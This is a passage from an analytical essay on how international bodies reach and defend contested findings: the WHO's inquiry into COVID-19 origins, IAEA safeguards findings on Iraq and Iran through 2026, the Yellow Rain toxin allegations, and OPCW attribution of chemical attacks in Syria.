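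SAGO judged that natural evolution could readily explain the virus's unusual features. One of them, a site that helps the virus enter human cells, also occurs in other coronaviruses. Biological data alone could not rule out human design, so the group promised to reconsider the question if new evidence appeared.

The group could say little about a laboratory accident because it lacked the evidence. The WHO had asked China for staff health records and safety documents from the Wuhan laboratories, about 500 genetic sequences from early patients, and details of the animals sold in the city's markets. China supplied none of these. Chinese scientists had collected the market swabs in early 2020, but SAGO learnt of the animal traces in them only in 2023, through foreign researchers who had analysed the data.

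Governments suspicious of China also withheld evidence. By 2023 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and Department of Energy favoured a laboratory incident, while the National Intelligence Council and four other agencies favoured natural exposure. The WHO asked for the data behind these assessments but did not get them. Germany replied that its own report was still in preparation. Intelligence agencies have reasons to protect their sources, but SAGO could not check where their claims came from. It had no original raw data from any government and relied mainly on peer-reviewed research.

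The Independent's *WHO expert group fails to find a definitive answer* reports that the chair, Marietjie Venter, told journalists the members also disagreed among themselves. Yungui Yang of China, Vladimir Dedkov of Russia and Sowath Ly of Cambodia asked the WHO to leave their names off the report, and Carlos Morel of Brazil resigned two weeks before it came out. Maria Guzman of Cuba stayed on as an author but objected in a footnote to evaluating a laboratory incident at all.

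Yang, Dedkov and Morel had made a similar objection to SAGO's preliminary report in 2022, because they saw no new evidence to justify more laboratory studies. Four of the five dissenters came from China or countries close to it, which suggests political pressure but does not prove it. The 2025 report gives no reasons for the withdrawals, and Guzman's footnote is a single sentence, so readers cannot weigh the dissent on its merits.

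Twenty-three of the original members restated their conclusions in *COVID's origins*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. They still held that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, and said they wanted to clarify the science because the politicisation of the subject showed no sign of easing. Their term had ended in October 2025, and the WHO had already called for members of a second group.

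### China's case

China's government published a white paper in April 2025 whose main conclusions, according to SAGO, were that China's share of the work on origins is finished and that frozen products from abroad brought the virus to Wuhan. It also pointed to signs of early infection in the United States and called for investigation there. SAGO found no new evidence for the frozen-food theory. It also reviewed reports of the virus in samples taken in Italy, France, the United States and elsewhere before the Wuhan outbreak and found that independent laboratories had not confirmed any case earlier than December 2019.

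Other parts of China's case are stronger. Chinese scientists shared the genome early enough for other countries to develop tests. China admitted three WHO missions, and its researchers followed one of the joint study's recommendations by testing 43,850 stored blood samples from Wuhan, and found no sign of earlier infection. Seventeen international experts had also endorsed the study's judgement that a laboratory incident was an "extremely unlikely" origin. In Beijing's view, the WHO then reopened the matter under American pressure without new evidence.

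China's refusals are weaker evidence of a leak than they first appear, because it has withheld data on markets and farms as well as laboratories. The market data might have strengthened the case for an animal origin and helped clear the laboratories, but they could also embarrass officials, since Chinese law prohibits the wildlife trade in such markets. American intelligence analysts suggested in 2021 that Beijing did not know where an investigation would lead. A government with that uncertainty has reason to refuse access whichever explanation is true.

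### The American withdrawal

Trump began to withdraw the United States from the WHO in 2020, and President Biden cancelled the withdrawal in January 2021. Trump started it again on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. In the order, he accused the WHO of mishandling the pandemic, failing to reform and being unable to show independence from its member states' political influence. He also complained that the United States paid the WHO far more than China did, though China has a much larger population.

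The US withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. Washington now deals with other countries' health ministries largely through bilateral agreements, and it has rejected the 2024 amendments to the health regulations. Argentina has also announced its departure, again citing the pandemic. China promised the WHO an additional $500 million over five years in May 2025, but the pledge did not include the records SAGO wanted.

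Public opinion has not followed the same lines as government policy. In a Pew Research Center survey from the summer of 2020, a median of 63% across 14 richer countries said the WHO had handled the outbreak well, but most people in Japan and South Korea disagreed. The survey did not include China, and it measured approval of the WHO's performance, which is not quite the same as trust.

### How much better conduct could have changed

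Better conduct by the WHO would probably not have obtained the missing records. SAGO had none of the joint study's most obvious faults, and China still refused to give it the laboratory files. Better conduct probably would not have kept the United States in the organisation either. Washington gave notice of withdrawal five months before SAGO reported, and its complaint about money had nothing to do with the origins study. If the WHO had criticised China openly, it might have escaped the charge of deference, but it might also have lost its access to Wuhan.

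There is one precedent for open criticism. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, the WHO's Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, faulted China for its secrecy, and the WHO advised travellers to avoid the affected areas. Within weeks China dismissed its health minister and began to report cases more fully. But the disease was already spreading in Beijing, and China had less weight in the world then, so the same approach might well have failed in 2020.

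The WHO's clearest avoidable mistake was the 2021 verdict. The team had not examined the laboratories' records and could have said so, as SAGO did four years later. Chinese officials could not then have cited a WHO report when they refused the audits, and American critics would have lost one of their best examples of deference to China. Accepting weak terms for the visit was easier to defend, because the alternative was probably no visit, and SAGO later used the patient and market data in the joint report.

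## When findings can lead to sanctions or strikes: the IAEA in Iraq and Iran

The WHO had to ask for the Wuhan laboratories' records, and China could refuse. The IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, has more legal authority. States without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promise not to acquire them, and each signs a safeguards agreement that gives the agency a right to check the state's nuclear material. If a state breaks the agreement, the agency's governing board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

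The consequences of a finding can therefore go far beyond embarrassment for a government, and twice a war has begun soon after one. The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, two weeks after the agency told the Security Council that it saw no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Israel began bombing Iran in June 2025, a day after the board found Iran in breach of its agreement.

### How inspectors reach a finding

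The state first declares to the agency how much nuclear material it holds and where, and describes the design of each plant. Like auditors, inspectors then compare what went into a plant with what came out and what is still there. If more is missing than measurement error can explain, they record it as unaccounted for. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what moves. Inspectors come most often where the material is most dangerous. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a weapon usually needs about 90%. Once a state has enriched uranium to 20% or more, the agency aims to check the stock every month.

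These checks cover only what a state has declared. To look for anything else, the agency studies satellite images, published information and dust samples. Work with uranium leaves microscopic particles that are hard to clean away, and a laboratory can tell from a swab whether someone has processed the uranium and sometimes which batch it came from. Under an additional protocol, which states may choose to accept, inspectors can also visit undeclared places and take samples there. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 until February 2021.

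The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, a report of 31 May 2025, gives an unusually precise example of the agency's accounting. In the late 1990s scientists at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran secretly made uranium metal. Iran admitted this in 2003, and the agency sealed the metal and the waste. It could not measure the uranium in the waste accurately, so it had to accept Iran's figure. In 2022 Iran sent 302.7 kilograms of the material to a plant at Isfahan and dissolved it, which allowed an accurate measurement.

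Nearly all the metal came from one imported batch with a known trace of uranium-236, an isotope almost absent from natural uranium. The trace was weaker than expected in the dissolved material, so the tank must also have held uranium from another source. Iran replied that the tank had contained leftovers from earlier work. The inspectors could work out how much uranium came from elsewhere and subtract it. If the trace was a tenth weaker, for example, a tenth of the uranium in the tank came from elsewhere. After this correction, the gap between the laboratory's uranium and Iran's 2003 declaration was far larger than measurement error could explain, and the agency does not know where the missing uranium is.

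Governments can also pass on what their intelligence services know. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran was hiding nuclear equipment at a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran. The agency could not confirm the claim at first, so it did not raise the matter with Iran. But from November its satellite images showed people scraping the ground there. It asked Iran for an explanation in January 2019, and in February its inspectors took their own samples and found processed uranium.

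### Where governments take over

Inspectors and analysts work for the agency's Secretariat. Its head, the Director General, reports to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states, and from then on governments decide. The Board can vote that a state is in "non-compliance" and, in the same resolution or a later one, tell the Director General to report the state to the Security Council. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions.

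In a 2025 commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, Darya Dolzikova distinguishes the Secretariat's technical work from the Board's political work. That year the Secretariat described some of Iran's conduct as contrary to its obligations and left the Board to decide whether Iran was in non-compliance.

The Secretariat's technical work and the Board's political decisions overlap. The Secretariat chooses which leads to follow and judges whether a state's explanation is "technically credible". It may also conclude that it cannot give an assurance about a state's programme. This leaves the state under suspicion, though not accused, until it clears the matter up. The Board shapes the technical work by ordering reports. In November 2024 it adopted a resolution from the United States, Britain, France and Germany that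 asked for a comprehensive report on Iran. The following June the same four governments used that report to propose a finding of non-compliance. Dolzikova accepts that Iran's complaints about a politicised Board "may technically hold some water", but finds them unconvincing as an attack on the report itself, because the agency had raised the same concerns under several Directors General.

### Iraq, 2002–03

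After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme while they were visiting its declared sites. They dismantled the programme and left in 1998. In November 2002 the Security Council sent them back under the agency's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, along with a separate team under Hans Blix that looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

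American and British officials relied mainly on two claims about Iraq's nuclear plans: that it wanted certain aluminium tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and that it had tried to buy uranium from Niger. ElBaradei told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that, after 218 inspections at 141 sites, the agency had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. He said the tubes were probably for ordinary rockets, as Iraq maintained, and the documents about Niger were forgeries.

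The agency had asked Washington in December for its evidence on Niger but received copies of the documents only in February. Jacques Baute, who led the agency's Iraq team, compared them with public records and with genuine letters from Niger's government. One letter, dated October 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Anyone could check this finding by looking up the minister's dates, without having to trust the agency. Within months the White House admitted that the uranium claim should not have been in President Bush's State of the Union address.

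On 16 March, however, Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong and that the agency had consistently missed what Saddam Hussein was doing. The invasion began four days later. As Dolzikova notes, the agency's earlier failures in Iraq had lowered its credibility in Washington. A government can reasonably discount a clearance from a body it thinks is too quick to clear the guilty, just as suspected bias weakens a report of harm. But ElBaradei had asked for only a few more months of inspections, and a government that was really unsure could have waited.

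The finding probably improved the agency's standing with everyone else. American search teams in occupied Iraq found no revived nuclear programme either. In 2005 Washington tried to deny ElBaradei a third term but found almost no support, and he and the agency shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize. In February 2006 the Board voted by 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China in favour. Iran had just restarted its enrichment work, so the vote did not reflect only trust in the agency. Still, neither Russia nor China argued then that the agency was merely doing Washington's work, which would have been a hard case to make so soon after Iraq.

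### The quarrel over intelligence, 2012–14

Iraq also changed how the agency worked, because inspectors had mostly checked declared plants one at a time and Iraq had hidden its weapons work elsewhere. The agency gradually moved to judging each state as a whole, an approach it calls the state-level concept. It combines every kind of evidence and plans inspections around the easiest routes by which that state could obtain material for a bomb. As a result, two countries with identical reactors may receive different numbers of inspections.

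Russia led the objections at the agency's 2012 General Conference, where all member states sit. Its diplomats argued that the Secretariat had introduced the approach without proper approval, and that judging whole states would let in political opinions about which governments were trustworthy. They also feared that intelligence services could steer the inspectors by choosing what to hand over. They had in mind the agency's long account of Iran's suspected weapons research, published in November 2011, which drew on information from more than ten governments and which Moscow had called political.

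The Secretariat explained its approach in a 2013 report and at greater length in a 2014 supplementary document, both of which the IAEA still cited in 2025. It listed objective factors that could justify treating states differently, such as the kind of agreement a state has signed and the nuclear plants it runs. It also assured members that it would check outside information before relying on it and that the concept gave it no new legal powers. The General Conference took note in 2014, and the dispute died down.

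Russia had its own interests, since it had built Iran's power reactor at Bushehr. But it objected to the procedure more than a decade before the Iran findings of 2025, which is some evidence that it did not invent the complaint in response to them. The complaint is also hard to satisfy, because if the agency had ignored intelligence from interested governments, it would have had little reason to look in Turquzabad.

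### The Iran report of May 2025

The report the Board had ordered covered Turquzabad, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan, four places inspectors had been asking about since 2019. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, who wanted the Board to refer Iran to the Security Council, listed the report's new findings in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025). For the first time, the agency linked the four places to one another and to the uranium missing from the Tehran laboratory. It concluded that Iran had run an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s.

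According to the agency, Iranian scientists at Lavisan-Shian in 2003 made small devices that release a burst of neutrons to start a nuclear explosion, and tested them with explosives on 15 February and 3 July. At Marivan they carried out four tests of a full-scale implosion system, in which explosives squeeze the core of a bomb. Varamin was a pilot plant for processing uranium. When it closed, its staff packed equipment and material into 13 containers and classed five of them as essential. The containers went to Turquzabad, where uranium particles also matched the metal from the Tehran laboratory. The agency believes that some containers left the site intact in 2018 and does not know where they are.

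Almost all of this happened before 2004. In the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* (2025), Kelsey Davenport judged that the agency had added detail to an account already known in outline. She noted that it had found "no credible indications" of an ongoing, undeclared structured programme, and that American intelligence agreed. She advised against censuring Iran while it was still negotiating with the United States.

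The more urgent danger was Iran's known stockpile of enriched uranium. In his June 2025 *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Rafael Grossi warned that Iran had accumulated more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. No other state without nuclear weapons was making such material.

### Iran's objections

Iran replied on 3 June in a note that the agency circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It mainly complained that the findings came from Israel, which had sabotaged Iran's plants and killed its scientists.

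The complaint fits some of the findings much better than others. The agency needed no Israeli help to measure how much uranium was missing, because the material had been under its own seal. It also collected the particles itself. Iran says saboteurs planted them, and on 28 May it showed agency officials documents and two emails as proof. The inspectors had noticed many security cameras at Turquzabad and asked for footage. Iran said it had installed the cameras only after Netanyahu's speech, but the agency had found pictures of them from before the speech, some in Iranian media. Iran denies that such pictures exist.

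Marivan is a weaker case. The agency had ground photographs taken by others. It matched the outline of the mountains in them to satellite images and later compared the photographs with the site. This established where the photographs were taken, but not necessarily what the equipment in them was for. Other governments cannot easily check the agency's finding about the equipment's purpose, because they have not seen all the evidence behind it.

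Iran also objected that the agency was reopening a closed file. In December 2015 the Board had ended its inquiry into past weapons work as part of the nuclear deal, under which Iran limited its programme in return for relief from sanctions. Davenport rejects the objection because Iran still has to account for its nuclear material, however old. But the agency had reported in 2022 and 2023 that the questions about Lavisan-Shian and Marivan were "no longer outstanding at this stage", and it later discussed both at length. It explained that "no longer outstanding" had never meant "resolved". A government that had read the earlier reports in good faith could reasonably have felt misled.

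Iran's best point is that it had too little time to answer. It said that inspectors had never asked it about the uranium containers at Varamin and had not told it that the particles at Turquzabad matched the laboratory's metal. The agency maintained that it had told Iran about the match, but conceded in a footnote that it had done so only recently and that Iran might need longer to reply. The agency could not have waited without missing the Board's deadline.

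Two inspectors had also just made a mistake by taking some pages describing Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, back to Vienna after a visit on 14 May. The agency returned the pages on 26 May and expressed regret, according to its report of 3 September 2025. Iran barred both inspectors. The agency thought this unjustified because the pages contained nothing that endangered the plant's security, but the mistake had given Iran a grievance two weeks before a vote.

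### The vote and the strikes

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA Board adopted a resolution finding that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material amounted to non-compliance, but it put off reporting the matter to the Security Council. *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025) lists each member's vote.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
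|---|---|---|---|
| NATO members, Australia, Japan and South Korea | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Russia and China | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All other voting members | 6 | 1 | 11 |

Burkina Faso voted with Russia and China, while Argentina, Colombia, Ecuador, Georgia, Morocco and Ukraine voted with the West. Those abstaining included India, Brazil, South Africa, Egypt and Indonesia, all members of BRICS along with Iran, Russia and China. Paraguay and Venezuela had no vote. TASS's *IAEA Board of Governors passes anti-Iranian revolution* quotes Russia's envoy, Mikhail Ulyanov, as writing that the text lacked "wide and convincing support".

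Israel attacked the next morning, and the United States later joined. By 24 June they had hit seven facilities that held nuclear material, as well as an unfinished reactor. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation until its Supreme National Security Council was satisfied about, among other things, the security of its nuclear sites and scientists.

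Iranian leaders accused the agency of preparing the attack and complained that Grossi had not condemned the strikes. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, held the agency and Grossi "fully responsible for this sordid state of affairs". Grossi has said that he stands by the report and has denied that it gave cover for the use of force. On 13 June he told the Board that nobody should attack nuclear facilities under any circumstances. He did not single out the attackers, but he had not singled out Russia over the Zaporizhzhia power plant in Ukraine either, which exasperated the Ukrainians.

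The report probably did not cause the attack. Israel cited its own intelligence, and a campaign on that scale takes far longer than two weeks to prepare. The report's finding of no sign of a current weapons programme was also the best argument against an urgent strike. Israel and the United States set that finding aside, as Washington had set aside ElBaradei's. But the attackers could cite the Board's resolution to justify the strikes. If anyone in Vienna made the strikes easier to defend, it was mainly the four governments that proposed the resolution, knowing how tense the situation was.

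### Grossi's candidacy

Grossi has since become a candidate for UN Secretary-General. In August 2026, he described his bid as very competitive in an interview with Idiart, *Rafael Grossi* (2026). In late October, *Who's who in the race to lead UN* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, listed him as one of seven candidates.

Grossi's opponents have used his candidacy against him, though the clearest case is closer to a threat than an argument about bias. In Sputnik Iran's *Iran Could Deny Grossi the Post of UN Secretary-General* (2026), a Persian-language story from Russia's state news agency, Rajab Safarov, the head of a centre for Iranian studies, warned that "this game" would have more serious consequences than it seemed. The headline also included the claim that Iran could end Grossi's political career.

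The May 2025 report came out before Grossi was formally a candidate, and its main concerns date from before his tenure. His later statements do involve a conflict of interest, but it does not obviously favour one side. The United States, Britain, France, Russia and China can each veto a candidate, so Grossi has reason not to offend any of them. A rule that the Director General may not seek another international post while in office would prevent this conflict.

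### From the second war to the November Board

In September 2025, around the time that the UN's old sanctions on Iran came back into force, Iran and the agency agreed on a way to resume inspections. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution demanding full compliance, and Iran cancelled the agreement (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Three months into the war, whose stated aim was to keep Iran from building a bomb, the agency had made no major change to its assessment of the nuclear programme (Reuters' *IAEA finds little change in Iran nuclear program after war* (2026)).

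In June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand that Iran declare its remaining enriched uranium, according to diplomats cited in Reuters' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks, diplomats say* (2026). On 9 September it reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* puts that vote at 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

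The Board's membership changes only once a year, in September, so the same governments voted in November 2025, June 2026 and September 2026. Over those ten months, support rose from 19 to 23 and abstentions fell from 12 to 8. The governments in the middle did not become more sympathetic to Iran after two rounds of bombing. Some may have changed their votes because of American lobbying, but Iran's long refusal to account for its uranium is at least as likely a reason.

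The great powers did not change their positions. Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. Wells Griffith, the American ambassador to the agency, speaking also for Britain, France and Germany, said the referral was necessary to show that safeguards are not optional. The Arms Control Association reports both positions in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) and expects no action from the Council because Russia and China have vetoes.

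China and Russia had voted the other way in 2006. The agency's methods have changed since then, but relations between the powers have changed far more. Russia is at war in Ukraine and has used Iranian drones there. Both governments can also now argue that one of Iran's accusers has bombed it.

Grossi told the Board in November 2026 that inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the previous quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran had still not let them into any of the bombed sites. It had also not accounted for its most dangerous material, uranium enriched to 60%, of which it had an estimated 440.9 kilograms before the 2025 strikes. The agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235, contained in about 42 kilograms of uranium at that level, as roughly enough for one weapon, so the stock would be enough for ten if Iran enriched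 it further. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of it survive at one site.

Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, the day of the vote, but no inspector has seen it. The agency had planned to inspect it on the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency's admission that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material.

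### What the refusal proves

Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while President Trump threatens further attacks. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) adds that Tehran has protested against an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme and wants assurances that nobody will misuse what inspectors learn. The four Western governments call this "stonewalling" and quote Grossi's view that no technical obstacle remains.

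Iran's fear is hard to dismiss, because two nuclear-armed states bombed sites that were under inspection. Dolzikova warns that other governments may conclude that openness offers no protection and may even help an enemy choose its targets. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off, which makes refusing inspections weaker evidence of guilt than it would be in peacetime.

Fear of attack does not fully explain Iran's resistance to inspections. Iran gave poor answers about Varamin and Turquzabad for years before the 2025 strikes on its nuclear plants. Its agreement already allows it to reject individual inspectors, and after the strikes the agency offered to adapt its procedures to Iran's security concerns. In August 2025 Iran instead proposed that the agency request inspections of undamaged sites case by case, and negotiate access to damaged sites only after Iran had reported on them. Even a confidential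 statement of where the uranium is could help an attacker if it leaked. But a government planning to build a bomb would also keep the location secret, and the agency cannot tell which motive Iran has without inspecting the sites.

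## When a body must name the culprit: chemical weapons inquiries

The IAEA does not know where Iran's uranium is, but it has never had to determine whose uranium it is. After a gas attack in a war, several armies may have been within reach, and each can blame another. Investigators then have to establish who carried out the attack as well as what happened. Naming the attacker, called attribution, reduces trust in an assessment body far more than establishing what happened.

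### Why an attribution is harder to accept

Evidence of what happened in a suspected attack is largely chemical. Investigators can divide a sample among laboratories in several countries, and a government that doubts the results can test a portion itself. Evidence of who carried out the attack is more likely to be a flight record, an intercepted message or a witness. The accused government holds some of this evidence, and rival intelligence services hold much of the rest.

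Naming the culprit also raises the stakes, because a finding that a particular air force dropped chlorine may lead to sanctions or missile strikes, and the accused state's allies must either defend it or abandon it. Every government can condemn a chlorine attack when nobody has been named as the attacker.

Governments have never agreed how much proof an attribution needs. *Weapons of war or ravages of nature* (1992), a commentary on investigating alleged attacks, argues that requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt will let some guilty states escape, while accepting less will make some innocent ones suffer. Tucker (2001), in *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*, suggests matching the standard to the purpose, so that a balance of probabilities may justify an expression of concern, but sanctions need something closer to the criminal standard of proof.

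### The American charge of toxin warfare

On 13 September 1981 Alexander Haig, the American Secretary of State, announced that the United States had physical evidence that the Soviet Union and its allies had used poison as a weapon in Southeast Asia. The poisons were trichothecenes, toxins made by moulds that grow on grain. Two American reports in 1982 listed about 400 attacks since 1975. Nearly two-thirds were in Laos, against the Hmong, a mountain people whom the CIA had recruited to fight the communists. Most of the others were in Cambodia. Refugees described aircraft releasing a yellow liquid that fell like rain, and they handed in leaves with yellow spots.

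Haig's evidence came largely from one sample of leaves and stems from Cambodia. Chester Mirocha's laboratory at the University of Minnesota had found three trichothecenes in the sample, and later did nearly all the analyses behind the American case. Other laboratories could not repeat its results. The US Army's own laboratory tested 251 samples from alleged attack sites and found no trichothecenes, according to *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008). British, French and Swedish defence laboratories found none either. Minnesota's highest reported figure was 143 parts per million of the toxin T-2 in one sample. The American and British military laboratories could detect a few parts per million but found nothing in their portions of it.

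Mirocha's laboratory had handled much larger amounts of the same toxins for years, so traces may have contaminated the samples. Defenders of the American case replied that the toxins had decayed before the other laboratories tested the samples. Tucker cites a US Navy researcher who found that trichothecenes disappear from leaf surfaces in less than a week. Meselson and Robinson answer that no experiment has shown such decay in samples stored as these were. Decay is also a problem for the American case, because refugees gave blood weeks after the alleged attacks. When army scientists injected monkeys with T-2, its breakdown product was a useful sign of poisoning in the blood for only about six hours.

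The weakest part of the case was the control samples, which come from people or places with no known exposure and show how often a test gives a false positive. Minnesota reported toxins in nearly 40% of some 80 blood and urine samples from alleged victims and said its controls tested negative, but it published few details of them. In 1987 an American military intelligence report listed 146 people as controls, 24 of whom had tested positive. If that is right, alleged victims were less than two and a half times as likely to test positive as controls.

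Katz and Singer give a conflicting account in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (2007), based on 8,529 pages of declassified documents. They write that every control tested negative, and that 26 of the 146 alleged victims whose samples were analysed tested positive. Both accounts contain the number 146, so they may describe the same people under opposite labels. The samples have been destroyed, so nobody can retest them to settle the point.

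### Pollen and bees

In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, found under a microscope that a yellow sample was mainly pollen. Laboratories in several countries eventually found the same in at least 100 such samples. American officials suggested that the Soviets had added the pollen so that the toxins would lodge in victims' lungs. Sharon Watson, the army analyst who had first proposed trichothecenes as the toxins, called it a "very clever, clever mixture".

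Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, doubted this and took samples to Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution. She found that the pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots, even on one leaf, contained the same mixture. A weapon mixed in a Soviet factory should have been more uniform. Thomas Seeley, a Yale biologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, heard a description of the spots in April 1983 and recognised bee droppings. The pollen grains were hollow, as they are after bees digest them.

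In March 1984 Meselson, Seeley and the Thai bee specialist Pongthep Akratanakul watched a swarm near Chiang Mai drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. The bees flew too high to be easily seen. Hmong refugees who said they had witnessed chemical attacks identified bee droppings as the poison.

The American government's own investigators also had doubts. From late 1983 a joint team from the State and Defense Departments interviewed refugees again. One man who had said he saw six people die now said that others had told him about it. A resistance leader who had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks supposedly happened had never seen one. In November 1985 the team cabled Washington that its information was too incomplete or implausible to support conclusions. The government did not publish this, and the cables came out only through freedom of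 information requests. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) pointed out that the government's 1987 report on Soviet treaty compliance repeated the charge.

### The UN group and the two sides since

In December 1980 the UN General Assembly had voted 78 to 17, with 36 abstentions, to send an expert group. The Soviet Union and its allies opposed it, and Laos and Vietnam refused to let it in. The experts could only interview refugees and test samples people gave them in Thailand and Pakistan. Two Hmong refugees said that yellow powder had injured their skin two weeks earlier, but doctors found a fungal infection at least three months old. *Report on UN Chemical Weapons (CW) Experts* (1982), a cable to Washington from the US Mission to the UN, reproduces the group's conclusions. The experts could not call the allegations proven, but they "could not disregard the circumstantial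 evidence" that someone had used a toxic chemical in some instances, so each side could quote part of the conclusions in its favor.

The Soviet ambassador, Troyanovsky (1982), had already sent the UN a review by Soviet experts that called the American charges a fabrication. The Soviets also proposed that American defoliants had caused elephant grass to spread across Vietnam, and that mould spores from the grass had drifted over Laos and Cambodia. Scientists found this far-fetched. The Soviet denial was largely sound, but Tucker thinks the elephant grass explanation only increased suspicion of Moscow.

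By 2001 the United States had still not withdrawn the charge, and Watson and two other analysts stood by it. Katz and Singer hold that somebody used chemical or toxin weapons, but they cannot say which agent or who was responsible. They point out that bees cannot account for attacks on the ground, gas of other colours or similar reports from Afghanistan. They scored 12 blocks of evidence themselves, and they admit that a researcher's bias could greatly affect the result. They tested the method on Sherlock Holmes stories, among other cases. Katz was also a State Department consultant.

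Meselson and Robinson conclude that nobody used anything beyond riot-control agents such as tear gas. No one recovered a chemical munition, and a former CIA officer wrote that none of the hundreds of Vietnamese soldiers he and his colleagues questioned knew of such weapons. Katz and Singer give more weight to refugee interviews from before 1983, because refugees later learnt that victims might gain from their claims. Meselson and Robinson prefer the later interviews, because the earlier interviewers had asked leading questions and spoken only to people who claimed to have seen attacks.

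Bees almost certainly produced the yellow spots, and the toxin evidence is very weak. It is harder to prove that no one used any chemical during a decade of fighting in places outsiders could not visit. The US government did much of the damage to trust in the inquiry by publicly accusing a rival before other laboratories had confirmed the result, and by keeping its own team's doubts secret. Three US Army scientists later called the inquiry "a prime example of how not to conduct an investigation".

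### An inquiry that could name the guilty in Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, was meant to prevent such improvised inquiries. Its inspection body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has an agreed set of procedures for collecting and testing samples. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes. Reports of gas attacks continued, so the OPCW sent a Fact-Finding Mission, which could say whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them.

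In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a joint UN-OPCW investigation to fill this gap. The investigation blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for one with mustard gas. Russia, Syria's main ally, disputed the findings against the government but voted to renew the investigation's mandate in November 2016. In February 2017 Russia vetoed sanctions based on those findings.

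Russia turned against the investigation itself after a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The United States blamed Syria within days and fired missiles at the Shayrat airbase. Russia vetoed another renewal of the investigation on 24 October, two days before the investigators also blamed the Syrian government. It cast two more vetoes in November, and the investigation ended.

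Russia complained that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had taken no samples at Shayrat. Both points were true, although an armed group linked to al-Qaeda controlled Khan Shaykhun. But Russia had also rejected the earlier findings against Syria, its ally, and had still let the investigation continue. The main difference this time was that another such finding would do Russia more harm. Moscow had helped to arrange the deal under which Syria gave up its sarin, and the United States had already fired missiles at Syria after the accusation. Better fieldwork would have removed Russia's best argument, but Russia would probably still have used its veto.

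### Attribution by majority vote

Britain and its allies then took the question to the OPCW's member states, none of whom has a veto. Britain had its own reason to want culprits named, because a nerve agent had poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in March 2018. On 27 June, a special session voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) lists the countries on each side.

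| Group | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| NATO members, Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea | 33 | 0 |
| Russia, China, Iran and Syria | 0 | 4 |
| African states | 9 | 7 |
| All others | 40 | 13 |

The Gulf monarchies and much of Latin America voted with the West. India and South Africa voted against, so opposition went beyond Syria's allies. The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, and it received 77%. Another 26 states abstained, according to the yearbook of SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. If abstentions had counted, support would have been 62% and the motion would have failed.

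Russia argued that attribution "goes beyond the mandate of the OPCW" (AOL, *Chemical weapons watchdog given extra powers after UK pressure*, 2018). The argument has some force, because nothing in the convention directs the staff to name a guilty state. But under the convention, investigators must report any information that could help to identify a weapon's origin. Russia's broader objection was that the decision would politicise and divide the organisation (Kalamanov, *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*, 2018).

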